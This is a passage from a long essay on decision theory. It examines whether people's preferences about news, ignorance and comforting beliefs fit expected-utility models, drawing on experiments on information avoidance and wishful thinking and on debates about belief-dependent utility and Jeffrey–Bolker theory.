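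But people have other reasons to stay ignorant. An insurer may ask about a genetic test, and someone who knows they have herpes may feel obliged to tell a partner. Neither the herpes experiment nor the Huntington's figure rules out these motives. They could explain part of the gap between the two herpes results, since a partner would presumably care more about type 2.

Insurers and partners are less likely to explain the results of a survey on Alzheimer's disease by Masatlioglu and colleagues. One gene that affects the risk of the disease has a protective, a harmful and a neutral variant, and most people carry at least one copy of the neutral variant. The researchers asked 626 people aged 40 or over whether they would take each of three hypothetical saliva tests. One identified both of a person's variants, one looked only for the protective variant, and one looked only for the harmful variant.

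Twenty-eight per cent of respondents said they would not take the full test. Of these, 19 per cent would take the test for the protective variant, but only 4 per cent would take the one for the harmful variant. If they were worried about what an insurer might infer, not finding the protective variant would also be mildly bad news, though much less damaging than finding the harmful one. A single utility curve over credence can produce the same pattern if it is concave below the person's current credence and convex above it, and if a fall in credence always lowers utility more than an equal rise raises it. But nobody in the survey gave saliva or received a result, and people might choose differently in a clinic.

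### Investors who look away

Many investors check their savings less often when they expect to dislike what they see, even though they have practical reasons to keep track. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi called this the ostrich effect in 2009. In 2016, Sicherman and colleagues found that investors were less likely to log in to their accounts on days when the market was down.

This finding alone is weak evidence of a preference over beliefs, because investors may have practical reasons for when they look, apart from any dislike of bad news. An investor who plans to sell some shares after a rise has more reason to look on good days. One who knows they tend to panic may avoid looking on bad days to keep from selling, a benefit that Golman and colleagues mention. The Michigan and Bonn experiments exclude this explanation, since participants had no later decision that the information could make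 worse.

Sicherman and colleagues also looked at weekends, when the market is closed and a second look at an account reveals nothing new. Investors were more likely to log in several times over a weekend if the market was up. The simplest explanation is that they enjoyed seeing their gains. As with the quiz in Bonn, the pleasure depends on attention, since the second look doesn't change their credences.

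An experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao, which Golman and colleagues also describe, comes closer to isolating the avoidance of bad news. Participants took an IQ test or let others rate their attractiveness, then received preliminary feedback hinting at their final rank. Those who had done worse than they expected were less likely to want the full result, and some of them paid to avoid it. As in the herpes example, inattention can't explain why they paid. The feedback was private, so no insurer or partner was involved.

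Regret could explain some refusals to know, even without any fear of the future. An investor who chose one fund over another may not want to know how the other did, because learning that it did better would make them imagine the money they could have had. Ho and colleagues included a decision like this in a questionnaire of 13 imaginary situations, which also covered health and other people's opinions of the respondent. The 380 respondents refused to know in 32 per cent of their answers, and the share ranged from 21 to 51 per cent depending on the situation.

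Regret explains the other evidence less well. People don't choose their genes, so they have no choice to regret. Everyone in Bonn and Michigan eventually learned the result, so they could delay regret but not avoid it. In any case, this kind of regret is a form of belief-dependent utility, since the investor has the same money whether or not they hear about the other fund.

It is harder to tell whether people want to avoid receiving the news or living with it. In *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, Brown and Walasek distinguish acquiring information from possessing it. Someone deciding whether to collect a Huntington's result may picture hearing it in the doctor's office and give little thought to life a few years later, when they will have had time to adapt. A person who dreads only that moment might be content to have known all along, unlike someone who dreads living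 with the knowledge. Both refuse the test, so the 7 per cent figure is consistent with either motive. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest varying the delay between a clue and the final result. If the preference weakened as the delay shortened, that would point to feelings that last as long as the wait, such as anxiety or hope. They knew of no experiment that had done this.

### Whether one person's choices fit together

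A majority can prefer early news even if no single person has a utility function. One function can fit a person's information choices only if those choices are transitive and stay roughly the same when a question is repeated. In most of these experiments, each participant is asked only once, so neither condition can be tested.

Of the people in the Michigan data who compared the clues in pairs, 79 per cent preferred the clue that could prove a win to the one that could prove a loss, 87 per cent preferred it to the worthless clue, and 72 per cent preferred the clue that could prove a loss to the worthless one. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that these figures satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on groups that here requires the 87 per cent figure to be at least as high as the other two.

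But three different groups answered the three questions, so the figures would look the same whether everyone's preferences were transitive or 34 per cent of people had circular ones. The 13 per cent who preferred the worthless clue to a possible proof of winning could all have circular preferences in one direction, and the 21 per cent who preferred the possible proof of losing to the possible proof of winning could all have them in the other.

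The second Michigan experiment asked each person several questions. In three pairs of clues, 67, 81 and 73 per cent of participants chose the clue that was better at confirming wins. Across any two of these pairs, between 65 and 79 per cent of people made the same kind of choice both times. Agreement would have been between 58 and 64 per cent even if each answer had been an independent draw with those overall percentages, so one choice helped to predict another, but only modestly.

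Preferring to confirm wins in one pair and losses in another does not by itself violate expected utility theory either. The clues led to different credences in each pair, so an irregular utility curve could produce both preferences. Different answers to the same question would be better evidence against a stable utility function, but participants saw each question only once.

Some choices form an orderly pattern within each person. Everyone in Ganguly and Tasoff's experiment who refused the result for type 1 herpes also refused the more frightening result for type 2. We would expect this if people weigh dread against $10 and differ only in how much dread they feel. Similarly, in the Alzheimer's survey, 98 per cent of the people who would take the full test would also take the test for the protective variant, and 97 per cent would take the test for the harmful one.

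Masatlioglu and colleagues found more variety when they gave 600 people a short intelligence test and asked them to rank four kinds of feedback. With the fullest kind, people would learn whether they had placed above an upper cutoff, below a lower one or in between. With two others, they would learn their position relative to only one of the cutoffs, and with the last they would learn nothing. About 18 per cent ranked no feedback above the fullest kind, but a third of these people ranked some partial feedback first. Each person's ranking fits a utility function, but only because a ranking has to be transitive. People could not have shown in a ranking that, when choosing between pairs, they would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

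The evidence for stability over time is better. Ho and colleagues gave their questionnaire to one group twice, four weeks apart, and concluded that the desire for information is a stable trait. In another study, people's scores predicted whether they would accept or refuse real information two weeks later. A person's attitude can still differ between health, money and reputation. A utility function allows for this, since a person can dread a bad diagnosis more than a bad investment. But a stable score shows only that people who are curious one month tend to be curious the next, not that their answers to each question stay the same or that their choices are transitive.

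Golman and colleagues found in their experiments on information gaps that what people want to know can also change within minutes. A utility function that includes attention can allow for this.

The effect of wording is harder to accommodate. Suppose a firm has already decided whether to hire an applicant, and offers a hint today and the answer on Friday, which economists call an information structure. Or suppose the firm will decide by a compound lottery, in which a draw today makes the job more or less likely and a draw on Friday settles it. If the probabilities match, the applicant can expect the same credences on the same days in both cases, so a utility function over credences has to treat them alike.

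Whether people pay to know or pay not to know can depend on how the choice is presented. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) presented the choice as an information structure in one treatment and as a compound lottery in the other. With the information structure, participants preferred to resolve the uncertainty early and would pay for information. With the compound lottery, they preferred to resolve it late and would pay to avoid information. The preference for clues that can confirm a win also depends on the presentation. Masatlioglu and colleagues report that later experiments reproduced it with information structures but not with compound lotteries.

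*Timing and skewness of information revelation* (Diecidue, Langer and colleagues) varied whether chance had already determined the outcome when participants made their choice, and found that this did not explain the difference in timing preferences. It could have mattered, because an applicant might reasonably be curious about a decision that has already been made, yet be content to wait for the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened.

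The working paper *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports a similar discrepancy. Most participants chose to find out gradually when they didn't know how much a prize was worth, but all at once when they didn't know how likely they were to win it. The pattern was the same for losses. Kreps–Porteus-type models predict the same choice in both cases. The paper's explanation is that people care about how they take in information as well as the beliefs that result.

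A modeller could recover a utility function by treating that process, or the wording of the question, as part of the outcome. But a function that depends on the wording no longer describes a preference about what to believe or when to believe it. If one person had both preferences that Nielsen observed, a trader who could switch between the two descriptions could charge that person to deliver the news earlier and then charge them again to delay it.

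## Choosing and bending one's own beliefs

Except for the fans who took imaginary pills, the people in the earlier examples could change their credences only by choosing what to learn. Armstrong's remark that judgements of fact and values are "not disconnected" in humans can also mean that wanting something to be true makes people believe it. This would be a bigger problem for expected utility theory, which treats utilities and credences as separate inputs. If a person's utilities help produce their credences, it is unclear which credences should weight the utilities.

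### Wanting only to be right

Suppose a football fan cares only about the accuracy of their own beliefs. Let p be the fan's credence that the team will win tonight, and let s be 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't. The fan's utility is

−(p − s)².

A credence of 0.8 scores −0.04 if the team wins and −0.64 if it loses. The function is another belief-dependent utility.

Now suppose the fan can adopt any credence at will. If the evidence supports a credence of q, the expected utility of adopting p is

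−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the rest is largest when p = q, so the fan doesn't want to change their mind without new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls a score like this strictly proper, meaning that anyone who uses it expects their present credence to score better than any other.

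Some other ways of rewarding accuracy lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and s, a fan at 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by staying there and only 0.30 by becoming certain of a win. The philosopher James Joyce argues that no legitimate measure of a belief's value can work like this. He holds that for any coherent credence, some evidence makes it the only rational one to have. If another credence scored at least as well on the measure, a person with that evidence could reasonably switch to it, so the first credence wouldn't be the only rational one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still dispute this argument.

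At a credence of q, the fan who wants only to be right has an expected utility of −q(1 − q). The nervous applicant's penalty for uncertainty was 4q(1 − q), which has the same shape, so the two want the same kinds of news. Someone who pays for news may therefore be curious or nervous. We could tell which by offering them a pill that makes people certain of good news. At a credence of 0.5, the applicant would gain 1 point by taking it, while the fan's expected utility would fall from −0.25 to −0.5.

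### A small pleasure and where it leads

Suppose the fan also gets pleasure worth 0.2p from believing that the team will win. By the averaging rule, this extra term does not affect the choices of a Bayesian who can only choose what to learn. Eliaz and Spiegler (2004), in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, show more generally that two people who disagree about which result is desirable can want the same information. They suggest that a model of people who protect their favourite beliefs should drop Bayesian updating.

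If the fan can adopt a credence directly, the pleasure does matter. The expected utility of adopting p is now −(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + 0.2p, which is largest when p = q + 0.1. A fan whose evidence supports 0.5 therefore prefers to believe 0.6. Whether the fan then prefers to go higher still depends on which credence the fan uses to judge the next change.

| Credence the fan holds | Expected utility, judged at 0.5 | Expected utility, judged at the credence held |
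|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.23 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

If the fan keeps judging by the original credence of 0.5, the fan stops at 0.6. But if the fan now judges by the new credence of 0.6, the best belief is 0.7, then 0.8, and so on until the fan is certain of victory after five steps in all. Each step looks like a gain of 0.01 when the fan takes it, but by the original credence the five together lose 0.15. Once certain, the fan doesn't want to go back, because someone who is sure of a win also thinks that being sure is perfectly accurate.

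A weaker pleasure only slows this down. If it were worth 0.02p, each step would be 0.01 and the fan would need fifty steps. Caring more about accuracy also makes the steps smaller but doesn't stop them.

The fan's utility function is −(p − s)² + 0.2p throughout, so the fan's tastes don't change. But the fan's choice changes the fan's credence, and "maximise expected utility" has no single answer until someone specifies whose credence to use.

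### Workers who stop worrying

In a 1982 model of people in dangerous jobs, George Akerlof and William Dickens assumed that people "have some control over their beliefs" (quoted by Eliaz and Spiegler). *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) summarises the model. Workers have accurate beliefs when they choose an industry, but they understand that they will later play down its dangers to reduce their fear, and that they may then not invest in safety equipment.

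An invented example shows how this can leave a worker better off. Suppose a job carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its second year, and the worker would lose 100 points if it happened. During the first year, the worker loses 50 points times their credence in the accident because of fear. At the start of the second year, the worker can buy equipment that removes the danger for 8 points.

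A worker who keeps an accurate credence of 0.1 loses 5 points to fear and 8 to the equipment, 13 in total. One who becomes convinced that the job is safe feels no fear and buys no equipment, but loses an expected 10 points to accidents. Self-deception saves 3 points. If the equipment cost only 4 points, the worker would do best to keep a credence just above 0.04, which is just enough worry to make them buy it and reduces the total loss to about 6.

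In this model, the worker judges which belief to adopt using the accurate credence held before taking the job, just as the fan used the original credence in deciding to stop at 0.6. A post on Econlib describes Akerlof and Dickens's workers as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational. But a worker who has come to believe that the job is safe will think the equipment is a waste of money at any price.

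The worker can also judge a law differently under each of their two credences. Suppose the government makes the 8-point equipment compulsory. The worker can then enjoy a year without fear and still avoid the accident, for a total loss of 8 instead of 10. They would vote for this law at the start but resent it by the second year.

### Beliefs that nobody chooses

A person who remembers choosing a belief for comfort may find it hard to keep it. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this problem by making the choice unconscious. Their agents enjoy expected future pleasures as well as present ones, so optimism makes them happier. Each agent has the credences that give the highest average happiness over a lifetime, after accounting for the bad decisions that optimism causes. The agents don't know that their credences are biased, and they update them by Bayes's rule.

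Brunnermeier and Parker evaluate beliefs using objective probabilities, which are nobody's credences in their model. They defend this choice by saying that objective probabilities determine how the agent's life actually goes. They also mention a variant in which beliefs reset each period as new information arrives. Beliefs would still be evaluated using objective probabilities in that variant, so it wouldn't produce the fan's drift to certainty.

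Their main result is that a little optimism nearly always does more good than harm. If we measure the harm from acting on a wrong belief by its squared error, moving the fan's belief from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 0.002 of pleasure and subtracts only 0.0001 for the error. The harm grows faster than the bias, so optimism should be strongest where mistakes matter least.

Taken literally, this implies that the best belief for the job applicant on holiday is complete certainty of having got the job, because the applicant has no decision that optimism could distort. An applicant who was already certain wouldn't pay anything for early news. But people do want early news, as most participants in the Bonn experiment did, so they can't be free to believe whatever suits them. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that other things may limit how far beliefs depart from reality, and suggest adding a penalty for large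 distortions. The only such limit in their basic model is that agents can't believe in impossible events, such as winning a lottery without a ticket.

The model also implies that people with the same tastes and information can disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, investors can buy or bet against an asset that has a 0.75 probability of doing well. At the market price, 78 per cent of them believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset. The other 22 per cent believe it is 0.38 and bet against the asset. Both groups are equally well off, because each can look forward to its own bet paying out.

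These investors satisfy Savage's axioms, which allow any coherent credences. Someone who watched them trade would see ordinary expected utility maximisers who were wrong about the odds. So people whose wishes shape their beliefs can still have a utility function, in the sense that concerns choices alone. But the investors would have had different credences if they had wanted different things, and the axioms can't capture that dependence.

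### The believer's two answers

Armstrong describes a person with a mistaken religious faith who wants to go on believing. The believer flinches from certain sceptical arguments, but is sure that their deity would protect them from doubt if they ever looked into those arguments. This person would say no if asked "Do you want to doubt your deity?" but would presumably say yes if asked "Do you want to learn the truth?" Armstrong calls the two questions equivalent and takes the different answers as a sign that the believer's preferences don't fit a simple model.

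But the questions are equivalent only if the faith is mistaken, which the believer denies. The case therefore differs from a framing effect such as the patient's response to survival and death rates, where the two descriptions are equivalent whatever the patient believes. Even someone who wanted only to be accurate could give the believer's answers. If their credence in the deity is 0.99, their expected accuracy score is about −0.01. Learning the truth would raise it to 0, while dropping to a credence of 0.5 without new evidence would lower it to −0.25.

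The believer's flinch from the arguments is better evidence of a wish to keep the belief. A person who wants to be accurate has no reason to avoid arguments that are free to read, though someone who is 99 per cent sure may not think them worth an afternoon. We could tell dread from boredom by seeing whether the believer would give up money to avoid reading them, as some people did to avoid learning their herpes results. A believer who did so would be treating the arguments as a threat, which is hard to reconcile with being sure of the deity's protection.

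The believer's response to arguments they do read is less revealing. Suppose they come across evidence that is four times as likely if there is no deity as if there is one. By Bayes's rule, their credence should fall only from 0.99 to 0.96, so someone who barely reacts to such evidence may just be updating correctly from a strong prior.

The believer resembles the fan at the end of the drift, whose certainty seems both pleasant and accurate. The wish for truth and the wish to keep the faith conflict only if there is no deity. With a credence of 0.99, the believer gives that possibility a weight of 0.01 in every decision, and so may never have had to rank the two wishes. The believer's choices are therefore very weak evidence of which wish they would put first if there were no deity.

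### Why separate beliefs from values?

In the LessWrong post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. The division matters because people treat beliefs as things that can be wrong but are more inclined to respect values. Dai's example was a proposal by Yudkowsky for an AI system that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by correcting people's wrong beliefs while leaving their values largely alone.

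Dai also passed on a point from Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum. If a credence function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, two probability functions can also represent them. One can then mix these two functions until it is no longer clear which contains the beliefs and which the values.

The sailor from the first example shows how this works in Jeffrey's theory, which assigns credences to the sailor's own acts as well as to the state of the boat. Suppose the sailor is as likely to go as to stay, and the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not. Each of the four combinations then has a credence of 0.25. Multiplying each credence by the combination's utility and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a second probability function, which favours the better combinations. The expected utility of going is proportional to its probability under the second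 function divided by its probability under the first. Averaging the two functions gives new credences, and dividing the second function by that average gives new utilities.

| | Credence that the boat is seaworthy, if the sailor goes | Undamaged year | Damaged year | Home | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0.50 | 200 | 20 | 100 | 110 |
| Mixed description | 0.71 | 134 | 33 | 100 | 105 |

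The sailor prefers going to staying under both descriptions, and in Jeffrey's theory every other comparison also comes out the same. The first description is of a sober sailor who cares a great deal about the result, and the second is of a hopeful sailor who cares less. We can't tell from the sailor's preferences alone which description is right.

Savage's theory requires the sailor's credence that the boat is seaworthy to be the same whether or not they go. It therefore excludes the mixed description, in which the credence is 0.71 if they go and 0.50 if they stay. The requirement is sensible for someone whose beliefs follow the evidence, since going to sea doesn't make a boat more seaworthy. But it assumes the separation that is in dispute. A sailor who has decided to go has a motive to think well of the boat, as Akerlof and Dickens's workers have a motive to think well of the industry they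 joined.

Dai's own tentative answer was that the division is convenient. When evidence arrives, a person with a credence function and a utility function has to update only the credence function, while a person with two probability functions would have to update both. Shared credences also make communication easier, because a trusted expert can report a conclusion without going through all the evidence.

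A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* answered that creatures that revised their goals as readily as their beliefs would soon lose the goals that help them reproduce. Another replied with the example of a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker each time it barks. The dog may have learned that barking leads to pain, or it may just want to bark less. A weaker connection in its brain between the usual triggers and barking would fit either description.

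Evolution gives some reason to expect beliefs to be mostly independent of wishes, because animals that believe what they like tend to make bad decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker doubt that this selection pressure removes all bias. The agents in their model bend their beliefs least where errors would do the most harm, which makes these agents harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias.

### Testing whether wishes bend beliefs

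If beliefs and values are separate, changing what people want to be true while keeping their evidence the same shouldn't change their credences. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that test this.

In the first experiment, participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. The experimenters had told them in advance which tilt was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds, whatever they answered. Participants could win money for accuracy, so they had a practical reason to report what they saw. The next three experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

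| Threat and task | Participants | Fall in accuracy when the pattern was dangerous, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, one tilted pattern | 60 | 4.1 |
| Loss, one tilted pattern | 221 | 16.5 |
| Loss, eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | 4.3 |
| Loss, more red dots or more blue | 407 | 8.5 |

Participants were less likely to recognise a pattern if it meant possible harm. The experimenters varied which tilt or colour was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the results. The effect was larger when the pattern was harder to identify. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and under 3 for the others.

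Engelmann and colleagues also asked participants in the shock experiment how confident they were, and paid them in a way that rewarded honesty. On average, participants put the probability that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6 per cent, when the true rate was 50. This small but statistically significant gap is evidence against the idea that people are Bayesians who merely choose what to notice, because a Bayesian's credences would have averaged 50 per cent.

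To explain such results, Engelmann and colleagues propose a model in which a person forms an honest first belief and then shifts it towards a more comforting one. The size of the shift balances the relief from anxiety against the money lost through errors and the mental effort of self-deception. Like the fan who stops at 0.6, the person judges the shift by the first belief, which limits how far it goes. Something similar may happen on a roller-coaster. Armstrong points out that people can be sure they are safe and still enjoy a feeling of danger.

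The model predicts that people will bend their beliefs less when errors cost more, and more when the threat is worse. The results mostly didn't support these predictions. In the first three experiments, raising the reward for accuracy up to 200-fold didn't reduce the effect. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but had no clear effect on their accuracy. Larger rewards helped only in the dot experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds to look, and only among those who worked harder and got more answers right.

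What these participants wanted affected what they believed, but they don't seem to have chosen their beliefs by weighing costs against benefits. If so, the distortion is better described as a fault in how they formed beliefs than as a way of satisfying a preference. Most showed some wishful thinking, but some were biased towards the dangerous pattern. Each person's tendency in half of the trials predicted their tendency in the other half fairly well.

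The evidence for wishful thinking is much weaker when people hope for something good. In the fifth experiment, with 600 participants, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of payments as either losses or gains. They again found wishful thinking about losses, but a tendency to be pessimistic about gains. Earlier studies of monetary gains had mostly failed to find wishful thinking, or had found it in only one task out of three. A 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people tend to predict the result they want, but did not find that they give it a higher probability.

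The fan who enjoys expecting a win therefore holds the kind of belief for which the laboratory evidence is weakest. Football fans do seem too optimistic about their own team, and Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that offering them up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct this. Wishful thinking could explain the optimism, but fans may also read more good news about their own team than about its opponents.

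### Forgetting bad news

People may also bend their beliefs after the evidence has arrived. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. He traced part of the difference to memory, since people recalled the two kinds of feedback unequally. Rewards for accuracy reduced the bias, which they didn't do in most of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. This may be because trying harder helps people remember feedback but doesn't help them see a brief flash.

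Selective forgetting breaks the averaging rule. Suppose a job applicant with a credence of 0.5 gets a hint that moves it to 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability. If the applicant remembers a good hint but gradually forgets a bad one, returning to 0.5, their credence will eventually average 0.625 across the two outcomes. Unlike a Bayesian, this applicant can expect to become more hopeful by asking for news.

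Forgetting could also remove the limit on the fan's optimism. The fan stops at 0.6 only if they keep judging by their original credence of 0.5, which requires remembering it, or at least the evidence behind it. A fan who forgets why they were once doubtful can judge only by the new credence. However, Zimmermann's results don't show anyone gradually becoming certain, and an applicant whose memory of a bad hint fades only returns to their original belief.

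### Approving of biased reasoning

Psychologists have usually assumed that people disapprove of biased reasoning and so must deceive themselves to do it. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, tested this by asking people what should guide beliefs about matters of fact. Most approved of at least some goals besides accuracy. Many accepted a role for social and emotional goals, and moral goals were especially popular.

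Participants largely reasoned in line with their stated views on bias. Those who approved of social and emotional bias interpreted facts in their own favour, while those who disapproved showed no sign of doing so. This is hard to explain if bias always depends on self-deception, though some people may have noticed their own bias first and approved of it later.

Jettinghoff also considered whether apparent bias is just reasonable doubt about claims that conflict with strong prior evidence, as it might be for the religious believer. He found that people doubted good evidence against their views, but they also counted anecdotes and a single non-expert's opinion as evidence when these supported what they wanted to believe, and a strong prior doesn't justify that.

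People who approve of their own bias are in some ways like Akerlof and Dickens's workers, who would choose the comforting belief even if shown the accurate credence. A modeller has a reason to include the value of such a belief in their utility function, but not in that of people who want their beliefs to follow the evidence and fail. In Jettinghoff's last two experiments, even participants who said that only evidence should count violated their own standard by giving more weight to anecdotes when they had a moral motive to do so.

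## Whether adding beliefs to the outcomes makes the claim empty

Most of the preferences described so far fit a utility function once the outcomes include enough detail, such as the date of the news, the fan's loyalty or the attention the applicant pays to the question. If this always works, the claim that people have a utility function rules nothing out. Armstrong made this objection in the original exchange, after Kosoy said that any agent's utility function can be defined. Armstrong agreed but called this trivial, because no two choices are exactly alike, so a modeller can add details until each choice is unique and then pick a function that always favours what the person did. In his example, the subject strongly prefers to put his left foot forward when he sees a deodorant advertisement on a Tuesday morning that is a prominent Dutch politician's birthday.

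### Making a circular preference disappear

A traveller who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Lisbon and Lisbon to Rome has no utility function over cities, because each city would need a higher number than the next all the way round the cycle. Suppose the outcome also includes the city the traveller turned down.

| Offer | What the traveller chooses | What the traveller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or Paris | Rome instead of Paris: 1 | Paris instead of Rome: 0 |
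| Paris or Lisbon | Paris instead of Lisbon: 1 | Lisbon instead of Paris: 0 |
| Lisbon or Rome | Lisbon instead of Rome: 1 | Rome instead of Lisbon: 0 |

The traveller now maximises utility every time. There are eight ways to choose from these three pairs. A utility function over cities fits all but the two circular ones, while a function over the longer descriptions fits all eight. Under the longer descriptions, then, no choice between two cities could be evidence against the traveller having a utility function.

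The travel agent's fees don't help either. If each swap is worth more to the traveller than its fee, a traveller who pays to go from Paris to Rome to Lisbon and back to Paris has bought three swaps, just as someone on a carousel pays for the ride and ends up where they started.

### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. If it is reasonable to mind being a coward, staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome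 from staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice's preferences aren't circular. The traveller can't use this defence, because having turned down Lisbon doesn't make Rome any worse.

Nervousness easily passes Broome's test, because a calm week is better than an anxious one, which makes it rational to prefer getting the job after a calm week. The test therefore doesn't rule out Kosoy's explanation of the holiday case.

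Pride is more difficult. Maurice's pride depends on what he does, but the singer who wants to believe their voice is good, whether or not it is, wants pride without the achievement. A hedonist would call this preference reasonable because the belief is pleasant, but someone who agrees with Nozick about the experience machine might not. So on Broome's rule, we may have to settle what is good for people before we can decide whether the singer has a utility function.

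A preference for stepping off with the left foot fails the test, unless stepping off with the right foot makes the subject anxious. Avoiding anxiety is reasonable, so the preference then passes. The rule excludes only a preference for the left foot that has no feeling or purpose behind it.

Under Broome's rule, decision theory has to consider which values are appropriate. Broome intended this. He was arguing against followers of David Hume who think that reason can criticise a set of preferences only for being inconsistent. He argued that if reason never requires indifference between two outcomes, consistency doesn't constrain preferences at all, because one can always remove an inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes.

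James Dreier defended the Humean side in 1996. On his view, a person's own preferences can settle which outcomes differ, whether or not those preferences are reasonable. This is close to Joyce's rule that a description is incomplete if the agent would care about some further circumstance. Dreier's view suits the question of whether people have utility functions better than Broome's rule does, since people care about many things for no good reason. But it also allows the left foot to distinguish outcomes if the subject really cares about it, so we need evidence that he does, apart from the one step that the preference was invented to explain.

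Such evidence is often available. If the applicant pays for early news because waiting makes them nervous, they should pay more when the odds are even than when they are 99 to 1. They should also welcome distractions while they wait and sleep better once the letter arrives. By contrast, a preference for stepping off with the left foot on one particular Tuesday predicts only that step.

### Gambles nobody can face

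Adding beliefs to the outcomes causes a further problem, even if everyone agrees on what to add. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern apply to every lottery over the outcomes. Suppose these include "got the job after a week of being certain of it" and "was turned down after a week of being certain of getting it". The applicant must then have preferences about a fair coin toss between the two, in which they are certain all week of getting the job but have only a one-half chance. An applicant who knew the odds and updated honestly would have a credence of 0.5, so they could never face this gamble.

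These impossible lotteries matter because the theory uses lotteries to measure utility. In the earlier example, the nervous applicant who waits at a credence of 0.5 has a utility of 99 if they get the job and −1 if they don't, which averages 49. But someone who waits at even odds faces both results with equal probability, so we can infer only the average from their choices. Utilities of 120 and −22 also average 49 and would lead to the same choices. To measure the two utilities separately, we would have to offer the applicant a job they were sure to get after a week in which they thought the chances were even.

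Caplin and Leahy's model assumes expected utility over the longer list, so it also assumes that people have preferences over the impossible lotteries. People can have opinions about situations they will never face, and they give such opinions when asked about belief pills and experience machines, so the assumption isn't absurd. But their choices between honest sources of news can't confirm those opinions.

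Savage's framework goes further and requires the agent to have preferences about every act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. One act gives the applicant "got the job after a week of wondering" in every state, including those in which the firm turned them down. The problem also arises without belief-dependent utility, since the sailor must have preferences about an act that gives an undamaged year in an unseaworthy boat. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, credits Rommeswinkel and colleagues with a version of Savage's setting for people who care about what their choices allow them to infer. This version recovers the person's prior beliefs if their tastes for beliefs are independent of their tastes for external outcomes.

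Dillenberger and Raymond avoid the problem by limiting the options to their packages of odds and honest news. Any mixture of two packages is another package that a person could face, so an experimenter could offer all of them.

Another solution is to deny that utilities have to come from preferences. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes both Savage and Jeffrey as treating preferences over acts with uncertain outcomes as fundamental, and develops an alternative. If utility is something like strength of desire, as realists think, the applicant can have a utility for "got the job after a week of wondering" without any preferences about impossible gambles. It is then hard to say what the number measures and how anyone could find it out.

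### Preferences over propositions

Jeffrey's own theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, does not use lotteries. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent has preferences over propositions, which can be about the agent, such as "I got the job and spent the week at even odds." The formula for the year on the boat gives the value of an either-or proposition, using the agent's credences as weights.

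The theory therefore never requires combining two outcomes with probabilities chosen by a theorist. If the applicant is sure that they will never be certain of the job while facing an even gamble, the proposition that they will be has a credence of 0, and the theory requires no preference about it. The drawback is that preferences over propositions can't distinguish the sober sailor from the hopeful one.

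In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues more broadly for this theory. He rejects the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of the complete physical state of the universe. On that view, a function that values consciousness has to include a way to detect it among the particles, and one that values the applicant's calm would presumably need a way to detect anxiety. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a complete description of the universe need not exist, because one can always add more detail to a proposition. The agent only has to assign coherent values to the propositions it can think about. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions".

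Kosoy agreed that utility shouldn't be a function of microscopic physics, but didn't think this was a reason to abandon utility functions. An agent's utility function can apply to a description of the world in terms of the things the agent cares about, such as people. Physics can come in later as a more detailed account of how those things behave. She also thought the proposal was incomplete, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise the propositions' values after an observation.

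Kosoy's version is enough for the job applicant, since "nervous all week" can be one of the terms. Kosoy and Demski disagree about whether anyone's list of terms is ever complete. Demski suspects that people could keep working out indefinitely how to combine what they value under different ways of seeing the world. Kosoy would model people as having preferences that change over time.

Another participant in their discussion suggested making utility a function of the agent's credences themselves. Demski called this an interesting alternative that he had never seen worked out from axioms. Economists already use similar utility functions.

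### What the models forbid

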